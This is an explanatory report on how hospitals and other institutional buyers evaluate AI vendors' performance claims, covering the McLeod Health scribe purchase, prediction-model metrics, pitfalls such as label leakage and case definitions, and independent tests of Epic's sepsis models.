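# How hospitals and other institutional buyers evaluate AI vendor claims before purchase

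## How institutions buy AI and what vendors claim

Hospitals, school districts, city departments and government agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) tools from companies under contract, much as they buy other software, for their staff to use on the people they serve. Some are predictive models, which score each person's risk of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Others are generative tools, which write text such as the note of a doctor's visit. The buyer usually starts with little more than vendor claims, the seller's own statements about what the tool does, and has to decide how far to believe them before paying. Most of what researchers know about how buyers do this comes from hospitals in the United States and England.

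### One purchase, from need to roll-out

McLeod Health, a nonprofit group of seven hospitals serving parts of North and South Carolina, chose an AI scribe in 2024. An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Frost, Collier and colleagues (2026), who all work for McLeod, described the purchase in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*.

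McLeod wanted to relieve its doctors of note-writing, some of which they did at home in the evening. In February 2024 its team searched two commercial directories of health technology, ruled out vendors over concerns about data security, finances or capacity to grow, and kept four. The team then wrote 15 scripts of common visits in family medicine, cardiology and general surgery, which included difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. Staff and hospital leaders played the patients. Three vendors recorded the visits live and handed over their notes immediately, with no chance to edit them, while the fourth worked from recordings. Twenty-five evaluators ranked the notes without knowing which company had produced which. Vendor 1 came first with 57 points, followed by vendor 2 with 44 and vendor 3 with 25. McLeod dropped the fourth vendor over its price and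 contract terms.

Vendor 1 then lost the sale after the two leading companies each demonstrated how their product would work inside Epic, McLeod's electronic health record (EHR) software. Of the nearly 20 physicians who watched both demonstrations, 90% preferred vendor 2. McLeod's technical reviewers agreed, citing features beyond the note itself, such as spoken commands, chart summaries and help with billing codes. McLeod cancelled the side-by-side trial it had planned. The blind ranking surely kept vendor influence low, but the final choice depended on two demonstrations in which the vendors played the clinician, and on features that nobody had tested blind. Frost and colleagues nonetheless present the whole process as low in vendor influence.

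In October 2024, McLeod began a 90-day pilot restricted to physicians who were already among the most efficient 30% at documentation. It enrolled 49 clinicians and analysed the 23 who met its minimum for use and data. Their median time in notes fell from 2.8 to 2.0 minutes per appointment. McLeod's leaders had set no numerical target beforehand. They weighed costs against clinicians' reports and decided to continue. They negotiated a new usage-based price with a monthly cap and opened the tool to other clinicians from January 2025.

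Buyers have to monitor an AI tool after they sign the contract, and they differ in what they track. Cleveland Clinic wrote onboarding milestones into its scribe contract and brought in more than 4,000 clinicians in four months, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), which some of the vendor's employees helped write. A year later, clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times were using it in 70% of eligible visits, a figure that covers only people who had already taken to the product. The paper also gives satisfaction scores, but no error rate for the notes.

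*Avoiding “shiny objects” and heeding “red flags”* (Glover, Pachamanova and colleagues, 2026) follows a large American academic medical centre that bought a tool for on-call scheduling and messages between clinicians. The centre abandoned the tool after two years because promised functions had not arrived and the link to its EHR did not work as advertised. While the centre was still choosing, the vendor's project managers kept leaving, and the vendor could not reassure it about staffing. The product was more communications software than AI, but AI vendors make the same promise of integration. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) found much the same stages, all slower than planned, when regional networks in England's National Health Service bought AI for chest scans.

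### Four kinds of claim

A vendor may claim that its tool is accurate, that it makes few errors, that it saves time or money, or that people do better because of it. Each claim needs a different kind of study, but vendors tend not to separate them in sales material.

To check an accuracy claim for a predictive model, someone has to run the model on people whose data was not used to build it, establish separately who had the condition, and count the model's correct and incorrect predictions. When those people come from another place or period, researchers call the test external validation. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *From bedside to bench* that models that do well on the population they were developed on often do worse elsewhere, and that external validation remains fairly rare.

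Error rates matter most for generative tools. To measure them, a reviewer has to compare the text with its source, such as the recording of the visit, using a definition of error set in advance. A wrong dose is worse than a clumsy phrase, and a reviewer can't find an omission by reading the note alone. McLeod's blind ranking recorded only which notes its evaluators preferred, so it could not show how often the notes were wrong.

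A claim about a tool's effect on time or money needs a comparison group to show what would have happened without the tool. Ideally, researchers assign clinicians at random to use the tool or to wait for it. If they can't, they can compare users with similar clinicians over the same months. McLeod had no comparison group, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude seasonal variation. They projected a revenue gain of $2,629 per clinician per month, of which only $379 came from billing for more complex visits. The rest came from an 8.5% rise in visits by established patients, although the leadership had asked clinicians to use any saved time to cut evening work instead of seeing more people. A busy season could have produced the same rise. Frost and colleagues also did not compare the gain with the full cost of owning the tool.

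Better outcomes, such as fewer deaths or shorter stays, are the hardest to show, because a correct score helps a patient only if a clinician sees the alert, believes it and can do something useful about it. Si and colleagues note, for example, that a model could predict psychosis accurately and still prevent little of it, because few effective preventive treatments exist. A randomised trial gives the clearest answer. Where a trial is not feasible, Si and colleagues recommend comparing periods before and after introduction, or following a long series of measurements, alongside interviews and other qualitative work. They find such studies worryingly scarce, even for tools in routine use. An article on devices cleared in the United States is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

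Vendors also cite a tool's popularity as evidence that it works. Chauhan (2026), a family physician and former telehealth executive, points out in *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)* that a tool's presence in 50 health systems shows adoption but is not clinical evidence.

### Reading an accuracy figure

Accuracy claims come in several measures, and a vendor can choose the one that flatters its product. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hospital patients will develop a condition. A predictive model scores all 1,000 and raises an alert for everyone at or above a set score, the threshold. With invented numbers, the result might be:

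| | Develop the condition | Do not develop it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Model raises no alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Both figures would look good in a vendor's brochure, but a nurse answering the alerts is more directly affected by the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who develop the condition. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are false. The number needed to evaluate is 1 divided by the PPV, which means staff must assess about 3.4 flagged patients to find one true case.

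Accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is 89.5% (895 of 1,000). A model that never raised an alert would score 95%, so accuracy is nearly useless for evaluating models that detect rare conditions.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the same model might catch 45 of the 50 cases, but false alerts would double to 190. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, while specificity would fall to 80% and PPV to 19%. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor that quotes only sensitivity.

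The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of a case and a non-case, so an AUROC of 0.9 means that the case has the higher score in 42,750 of them, ignoring ties. The AUROC is a fair summary of how well a model ranks people, but it does not show how many alerts a ward will receive on a given night.

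Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a model assigns 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the event. The AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the correct risks wrong. Chauhan imagines a model built in a hospital where 20% of patients deteriorate and then moved to a clinic where 4% do. The model may still rank patients properly but give risks that are far too high. In Chauhan's experience, companies often use one of these two measures to obscure the other.

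### Why the buyer knows less than the seller

Even a well-informed buyer depends on the vendor for performance figures. The vendor usually chooses the test data, including which hospitals and period they cover and what counts as a case. It can also run several tests and publish the best result. The model is proprietary too. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, describes vendors who cite trade secrets to avoid disclosing algorithms, training data and decision logic, and public purchasers who often lack the capacity to evaluate what they are buying. In interviews for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), companies that sell to governments in the United States and build on another firm's model, such as GPT-4, said they could not disclose information that they had no access to themselves.

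Buyers get some answers from using an AI system, but these come late and are unclear. If a nurse treats a flagged patient who then stays well, the alert may have been false or it may have led to treatment that prevented the illness, and the record looks the same either way.

Economists call a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad a "market for lemons", after the slang for a defective car. In theory, honest disclosure should solve the problem, because good sellers will prove their quality if they can do so easily, and buyers will assume the worst of those who stay silent. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Life Gives You AI* that sellers disclose selectively in practice. To test how disclosure affects buyers, they had participants work through three kinds of task over ten rounds, with the option of delegating each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of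 them poor. Without information about the systems, participants used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, although the benefit shrank when poor systems dominated. With full information, participants avoided the poor systems but still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The participants were individuals in a simulated market, whereas a hospital committee can demand documents and run tests. Still, the results suggest that even partial disclosure helps buyers if it is accurate.

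Many tools never go through a purchase like McLeod's, because they arrive as features of software the institution already owns. According to ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, 80% of hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 got some of them from their EHR developer. Institutions don't invite rival bids for a feature that arrives in an update. *Fairness Theatre* lists subscriptions, donations and very cheap purchases as other ways institutions acquire AI without review.

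From January 2025, certified health record software in the United States that offered a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including who funded it, what data it was trained on, how its developer validated it and how well it performed (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). An October 2026 federal rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes that requirement. The rule takes effect at the end of December, 60 days after publication, except for some parts that take effect on January 1, 2027. After that, buyers can still ask for the same facts, but the certification programme no longer requires vendors to provide them.

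### Which tools a regulator sees first

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and some software counts as a device. The law excludes software for administrative support, keeping patient records and general wellness (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). It also excludes decision support software that meets four conditions, listed in the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA says that software for time-critical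 decisions may fail the last condition.

A program that checks brain scans for bleeding is a medical device under FDA rules. In Si and colleagues' reading of those rules, an opaque sepsis alert would typically be one too. Chauhan warns that scribes and administrative summarisers generally reach buyers with no outside examination. A school district's software for identifying likely dropouts has no medical purpose, so it doesn't come before the FDA either. The agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, most of them through a route that requires substantial equivalence to a product already on the market. Generative tools have only begun to appear among them. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that on June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what the company describes as the first software device with patient-facing language models.

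Medical device rules differ between jurisdictions. Si and colleagues estimate that a web calculator for ten-year heart risk could be exempt from device rules in the United States, in the lowest class in Great Britain, and in a higher, more expensive class in the European Union.

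## Why a true performance figure may not hold at the buyer's site

An AI tool can perform worse at a hospital than in the vendor's tests, even if the vendor tested it honestly and a regulator cleared it based on the results. Every performance figure depends on which patients the vendor tested the tool on, how it defined a case and how it counted alerts, and any of these may differ at the buyer's site. Most of the research covers models that warn of sepsis or other illness, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that predicts which students will drop out of school.

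### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of people who have, or will develop, the condition. It enters the positive predictive value directly:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all patients who have the condition and trigger an alert. The denominator is that share plus the share who trigger an alert without having the condition.

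A model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% has a lower PPV where sepsis is rarer. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 patients include 70 cases. The model flags 42 of them along with 93 of the 930 patients without sepsis, so its PPV is 42 out of 135, or about 31%. Where only 2% develop sepsis, the same model flags 12 of 20 cases and 98 of the other 980 patients, and its PPV drops to about 11%. Staff at the second hospital answer nearly as many alerts (110 against 135) but find 12 cases instead of 42. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in practice, with sepsis in 2.2% of hospital visits at one American health system and 7.1% at another.

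A buyer that knows its own prevalence can do this calculation before it meets the vendor, but the result holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place, and often they don't. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested one model at one threshold in three hospitals around Boston. Its specificity was 99% in patients under 34 and 68% in those over 69. The PPV was also lower in the older group, at 14% against 23%, even though sepsis was ten times as common there, which should have raised it. This is presumably because many older patients have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis.

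### Case mix

The AUROC depends heavily on the test's case mix, the variety of patients it includes. Imagine 1,000 ward patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate, and a model that ranks a random case above a random non-case 75% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.75. An evaluator then adds 2,000 people who came to the emergency department with minor complaints and went home. None of them deteriorates, and the model scores them below a case 99% of the time. The AUROC rises to (900 × 0.75 + 2,000 × 0.99) / 2,900, or about 0.92. The model is no more useful to the ward doctor, who could already tell deteriorating patients from people with minor complaints.

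Specificity rises in the same way. If the model flagged 180 of the 900 ward patients who stayed well, its specificity was 80%. If it flags none of the 2,000 new patients, its specificity rises to 94%, although its alerts and PPV are unchanged.

A model has more trouble separating patients who resemble one another, because their estimated risks are similar, as Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. They cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in outside data. The outside data came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the outside figure rose to 0.68, so the narrower mix of patients accounted for about a third of the loss.

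The useful AUROC for a buyer is the one for the patients whose alerts staff will answer. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sepsis model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system had an AUROC of 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department.

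### What counts as a case

Testing a sepsis model requires deciding which patients had sepsis, and no single laboratory test can establish this. Billing codes are easy to obtain, and coders assign them after discharge from the diagnoses that doctors wrote down. Alternatively, a program can apply clinical criteria to the record, such as whether a patient received cultures and antibiotics while their organ function worsened. A patient with pneumonia and failing kidneys may meet the criteria although no doctor wrote "sepsis", while another may get the code on weak evidence without meeting the criteria.

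In a made-up example, 40 of 1,000 patients have a code for sepsis, 60 meet the criteria for it, and 30 are in both groups. The model flags 26 of the 30 in both groups, 6 of the 10 who have only a code, and 10 of the 30 who meet only the criteria. Its sensitivity is 80% when measured against the codes (32 of 40) and 60% when measured against the criteria (36 of 60). A vendor could truthfully print either figure. The higher one leaves out the 30 patients whose sepsis no doctor had named. These patients probably had the most to gain from a warning, and the model missed 20 of them.

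Billing codes also depend on how closely staff look for a condition. Dutta and colleagues point out that a hospital running a sepsis campaign may detect milder cases. Deaths per coded case would then fall even if the campaign prevented no deaths.

Clinical criteria for the same condition also differ. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits, they counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, and the AUROC of a single model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Diagnoses of other conditions vary too. In a study cited by Van Calster and colleagues, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52.

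### Timing

The definition also determines when the condition is considered to begin, and so how early an alert appears to be. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers use to train their models. An alert three hours before the patient meets that definition would therefore come, on average, four hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

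Timing matters even more when the model's inputs include what clinicians do. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 10:15 the model's score jumps, because patients with those orders often turn out to have sepsis. At noon the patient meets the formal criteria. An evaluator would record a correct prediction almost two hours in advance, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage. If a model flags 60 of 100 sepsis cases before they meet the criteria, its sensitivity is 60%. But if 40 of those alerts followed the doctor's own orders, only the other 20 could have alerted clinicians to sepsis they didn't already suspect.

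*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered relevant tests or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Excluding every score produced after those orders lowered the AUROC of the first Epic sepsis model from 0.62 to 0.47. Some of the drop may not be leakage, because a model has less data early in a stay.

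In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well models could predict patient outcomes from clinicians' actions alone, using 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. They gave the models basic details about the patient and provider, plus the first day's charges, which showed the tests, drugs and procedures billed but no test results. Without any direct measurement of the patient's body, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that used full records. For readmission within 30 days, the figures were 0.71 and 0.77. The comparison is rough because the published model covered only two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model meant to guide individual decisions should predict better than clinicians' actions already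 do.

They also describe how such a model could mislead. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result comes back normal. A model that has learned from test orders may still report a high risk.

Imaging tools can pick up similar signals. A model for detecting hip fractures, one of the examples collected by Van Calster and colleagues in 2023, had an AUROC of 0.78. When its testers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the figure fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. A buyer that uses different scanners, or marks scans as urgent in different circumstances, would be unlikely to get the original figure.

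### One score per stay or one every 15 minutes

Many hospital models recalculate each patient's score every 15 minutes. An evaluator can count each stay once, checking whether the score ever crossed the threshold before the patient developed the condition, or count each score separately, checking whether the condition followed within a set window. The table shows both methods for a hypothetical model and the same 1,000 stays, which last two days on average and include 50 cases of sepsis. In the right-hand column, a score above the threshold counts as correct only if sepsis begins within four hours.

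| | Each stay counted once | Each score counted, four-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| Total counted | 1,000 | 192,000 |
| Followed by sepsis | 50 | 800 |
| Correct alerts | 30 | 320 |
| False alerts | 95 | 5,736 |
| PPV | 24% | 5% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 4 | 19 |

Neither column shows the nurses' actual workload. The 6,056 high scores come from 125 stays, about 12 hours' worth in each. If the software silences repeat alerts for eight hours and the high scores are continuous, each of those stays produces two alerts. Staff would then answer 250 alerts to find 30 cases, or about eight per case. But an early false alert can silence a later one that matters. Tuttle and colleagues think this is why an eight-hour silence lowered the AUROC in their hospitals from 0.62 to 0.53.

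The length of the prediction window can matter more than the unit of analysis. Wong and colleagues, counting every score, found a number needed to evaluate of 24 to 69 with a four-hour window, but only 4 to 8 when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted as a success. With a short window, a useful alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false, while with a long one, even an alert days before sepsis counts as correct.

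Counting each stay once can also distort the AUROC, because evaluators usually represent a stay by its highest score, and longer stays offer more chances of a high one. Suppose each of a model's scores has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, whatever the patient's condition. The model will flag about 15% of patients scored for four hours and about 85% of those scored for two days. If the patients who fall ill are also scored for longest, the model will appear to predict illness. In the hospitals Tuttle and colleagues studied, the median stay was under five hours for patients without sepsis and almost seven days for those with it.

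The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, scored one model several ways on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Using each patient's highest score gave better results when they matched the observation times of patients with and without sepsis. Without matching, they followed patients without sepsis until discharge or the seventh day, which gave those patients extra time to reach a high score by chance. A buyer can't tell from the AUROC alone which way it is biased, and needs to know how long the vendor observed each group.

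### Calibration and net benefit

Calibration suffers more than ranking when a model moves to a new site. The most common problem is that all the predicted risks are too high or too low. Comparing the average predicted risk with the actual rate would catch that, but it can miss predictions that are too extreme, meaning too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones. For example, a model might predict 18 cases among 900 low-risk patients and 40 among 100 high-risk patients, when the actual numbers are 36 and 22. Both totals are 58, but the predictions for each group are wrong by about a factor of two. Developers often cause predictions to be too extreme by fitting a complicated model to too little data, so that it learns random quirks in that data along with the real patterns.

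Poor calibration can matter more than a difference in AUROC. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year heart risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2 would select 110. A buyer that chose by AUROC would have picked NICE Framingham and treated nearly twice as many men.

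Some products don't report risk as a probability. The sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues tested gives a score from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A given score also doesn't mean the same thing at every site. To catch 60% of cases, the four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues would have needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37.

None of these measures settles whether a hospital would be better off with the alerts than without them. Net benefit addresses that question by weighing cases found against false alerts. It requires the buyer to decide first how many patients staff should be willing to assess to find one case. If the answer is ten, the buyer accepts nine false alerts for each true one and should act on any risk of 10% or more. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give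 the formula:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is the odds at the chosen risk threshold, or the threshold divided by 1 minus the threshold. At 10%, w is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so nine false alerts cancel out one true case. The result is in units of true cases, so a net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding 3 cases per 100 patients with no false alerts.

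The model is compared with two policies that don't need one, assessing everyone and assessing no one. Assessing no one always has a net benefit of zero. The next table shows net benefit per 1,000 patients, again using the alert with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Assessments accepted per case found | Policy | 7% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (w = 1/9) | Follow the alert | 31.7 | 1.1 |
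| 10 (w = 1/9) | Assess everyone | −33.3 | −88.9 |
| 5 (w = 1/4) | Follow the alert | 18.8 | −12.5 |
| 5 (w = 1/4) | Assess everyone | −162.5 | −225.0 |

The same alert is well worth having at the first hospital. At the second, it is worth almost nothing if staff can spare ten assessments per case, and it does harm if they can spare only five. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, and its AUROC could be too, because AUROC does not reflect prevalence or the burden of a false alert.

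A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of risk thresholds. If the model gives risks, its sensitivity and specificity are recalculated at each threshold. The buyer should choose a reasonable range beforehand, then check whether the model's curve lies above those for treating everyone and treating no one throughout that range. Vickers and colleagues warn against finding the thresholds where the model does best and then adopting them.

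A model that ranks patients well can still fail this test if it is badly calibrated. If every predicted risk were a tenth of the true one, a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. Vickers and colleagues cite a real prostate model that underestimated risk and had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man with a raised blood marker.

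A miscalibrated model can still be useful. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women due for surgery. Its AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Even so, using the model gave a higher net benefit than performing the more extensive operation on every woman or on none, at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians had judged reasonable. The margin was modest at some thresholds. At 10%, the net benefit calculated from their counts was 0.443, against 0.428 for performing the more extensive operation on every woman. This difference equates to sparing about 13 in 100 women an unnecessarily extensive operation without missing any more cancers. They conclude that even a very high AUROC isn't enough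 to call a model useful, and recommend that developers always report a calibration plot and a measure such as net benefit alongside it.

The basic net benefit formula leaves out the price of the tool and the work of installing it, and it assumes that staff act on every alert. Flaws in the underlying test also carry over to the decision curve. For example, if doctors were already treating half of the patients counted as "true cases", the net benefit is too high.

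### What "validated" can mean

Vendors often describe a model as validated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that the term is ill defined and that people may wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster and colleagues argue that a single external validation shows performance in only one place and period, because patients, and how staff and equipment measure them, vary between hospitals and over time. They find no scientific basis for the common practice of calling a model valid once its AUROC passes 0.7 or 0.8. They also worry that journals that demand one external validation encourage researchers to report a single favourable setting.

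Their best evidence comes from a model that predicts death among patients hospitalized with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was a respectable 0.77, but the researchers would expect anything from 0.63 to 0.87 at a new site. Observed deaths there could be anywhere between 23% and 189% of the number predicted. A hospital would have learned far more from this spread than from the average, and a vendor with many customers could in principle report the spread for its own product. Even consistent results from dozens of sites would not guarantee the same performance at the next one, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before any hospital uses a model.

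## The Epic sepsis models: claims, independent tests and revision

Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of EHR software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Dutta and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Independent researchers found that the first version performed far below Epic's figures. A second version, released in 2022, has mostly matched the company's claims, although most of its alerts are still false.

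### Version 1 and the Michigan test

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about the patient, such as age or a laboratory result, by a fixed weight, adds the products and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, so that the model fits less of the random variation in its data. Epic trained the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's information sheet.

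The University of Michigan's health system had a licence for the model. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee overseeing machine learning there, noticed that vendors disclosed little about their tools, and nobody had independently validated this one. In 2021, Singh, Andrew Wong and others published a test on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They identified cases by federal surveillance criteria, or by a diagnosis code backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, and used only scores from before sepsis began. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

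At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%.

Reports of the study give three different figures for the number of patients staff would have to assess to find one case. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gives 8. This figure follows from the PPV and assumes that staff assess each flagged patient once and that sepsis at any later point in the stay counts as a success. Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for a policy of one alert per patient, although the counts above fit 8 better. The third figure, 109, assumes that staff reassess a patient every time the score exceeds 6, and it counts only sepsis that begins within the next four hours.

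Few wards would work like that, but the figure of 109 allows a check of the model's calibration. Singh explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* that the score reflects the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. A score of 6 should therefore mean a 6% chance over six hours, or roughly 4% over four. At that rate, staff should find one case in about 25 assessments, but they would have needed 109, more than four times as many.

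The Michigan team also examined whether the alerts could have given doctors new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. The same was true of 40% of the 1,709 whom it missed. By these figures, about 870 patients were treated late or not at all, and the model flagged about one in five of them. It flagged 38 hospital stays for each of those 183 patients.

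### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the conclusions in an emailed statement, part of which appears in the AI Incident Database. The company said the analysis ignored the tuning required before a hospital uses the model. It said Michigan's threshold was relatively low, which was appropriate for a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that a higher threshold would produce fewer false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses better.

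Epic was right that a higher threshold would reduce false positives, but it would also have lowered sensitivity, which was already only 33%, and it could not have changed the AUROC. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, according to Kamran and colleagues. Version 1 has static coefficients, as Dutta and colleagues note, so a hospital could adjust little beyond the threshold and who received the alert.

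Singh said that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and when it begins, and he did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and services, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. In Singh's view, Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, even though they miss some cases. Both AUROC figures could therefore be correct. A hospital that wanted warning of sepsis its staff had not yet noticed would have learned little from Epic's figure, and could have found this out only by asking how Epic defined a case.

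On Twitter, Singh asked people not to gloat over Epic's result. But he argued that Epic's models deserve more scrutiny than others because Epic also controls the platform hospitals run them on.

### Performance before treatment

Kamran and colleagues later showed how much the result depends on which scores an evaluator counts. For each Michigan hospital stay, they used the patient's highest version 1 score up to one of three points in time.

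| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any related test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC in the first row is higher than any Epic claimed, but it has no clinical meaning because it includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis. By discharge, the record contains the blood cultures, antibiotics and organ failure. In the last row, where the model would have to alert doctors to sepsis they did not already suspect, it ranks patients no better than chance.

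To estimate how much of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 came from having less data early in the stay, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If the lack of data affected both models equally, it explains about 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost, and the remaining 0.06 reflects that model's reliance on clinicians' actions. Kamran and colleagues suspect that Epic's use of antibiotics as an input contributed. Doctors often order blood cultures because they already suspect sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers excluded only scores after the first culture order, compared with 0.61 when they excluded only those after an order for fluids.

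### Version 1 at other hospitals

All these results came from one academic medical centre, but a 2023 study by Lyons and colleagues covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that it might be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

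*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for the nine hospitals. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The two lowest came from hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and the two highest from hospitals where 4% to 5% did. The relationship is loose, though, since one hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60.

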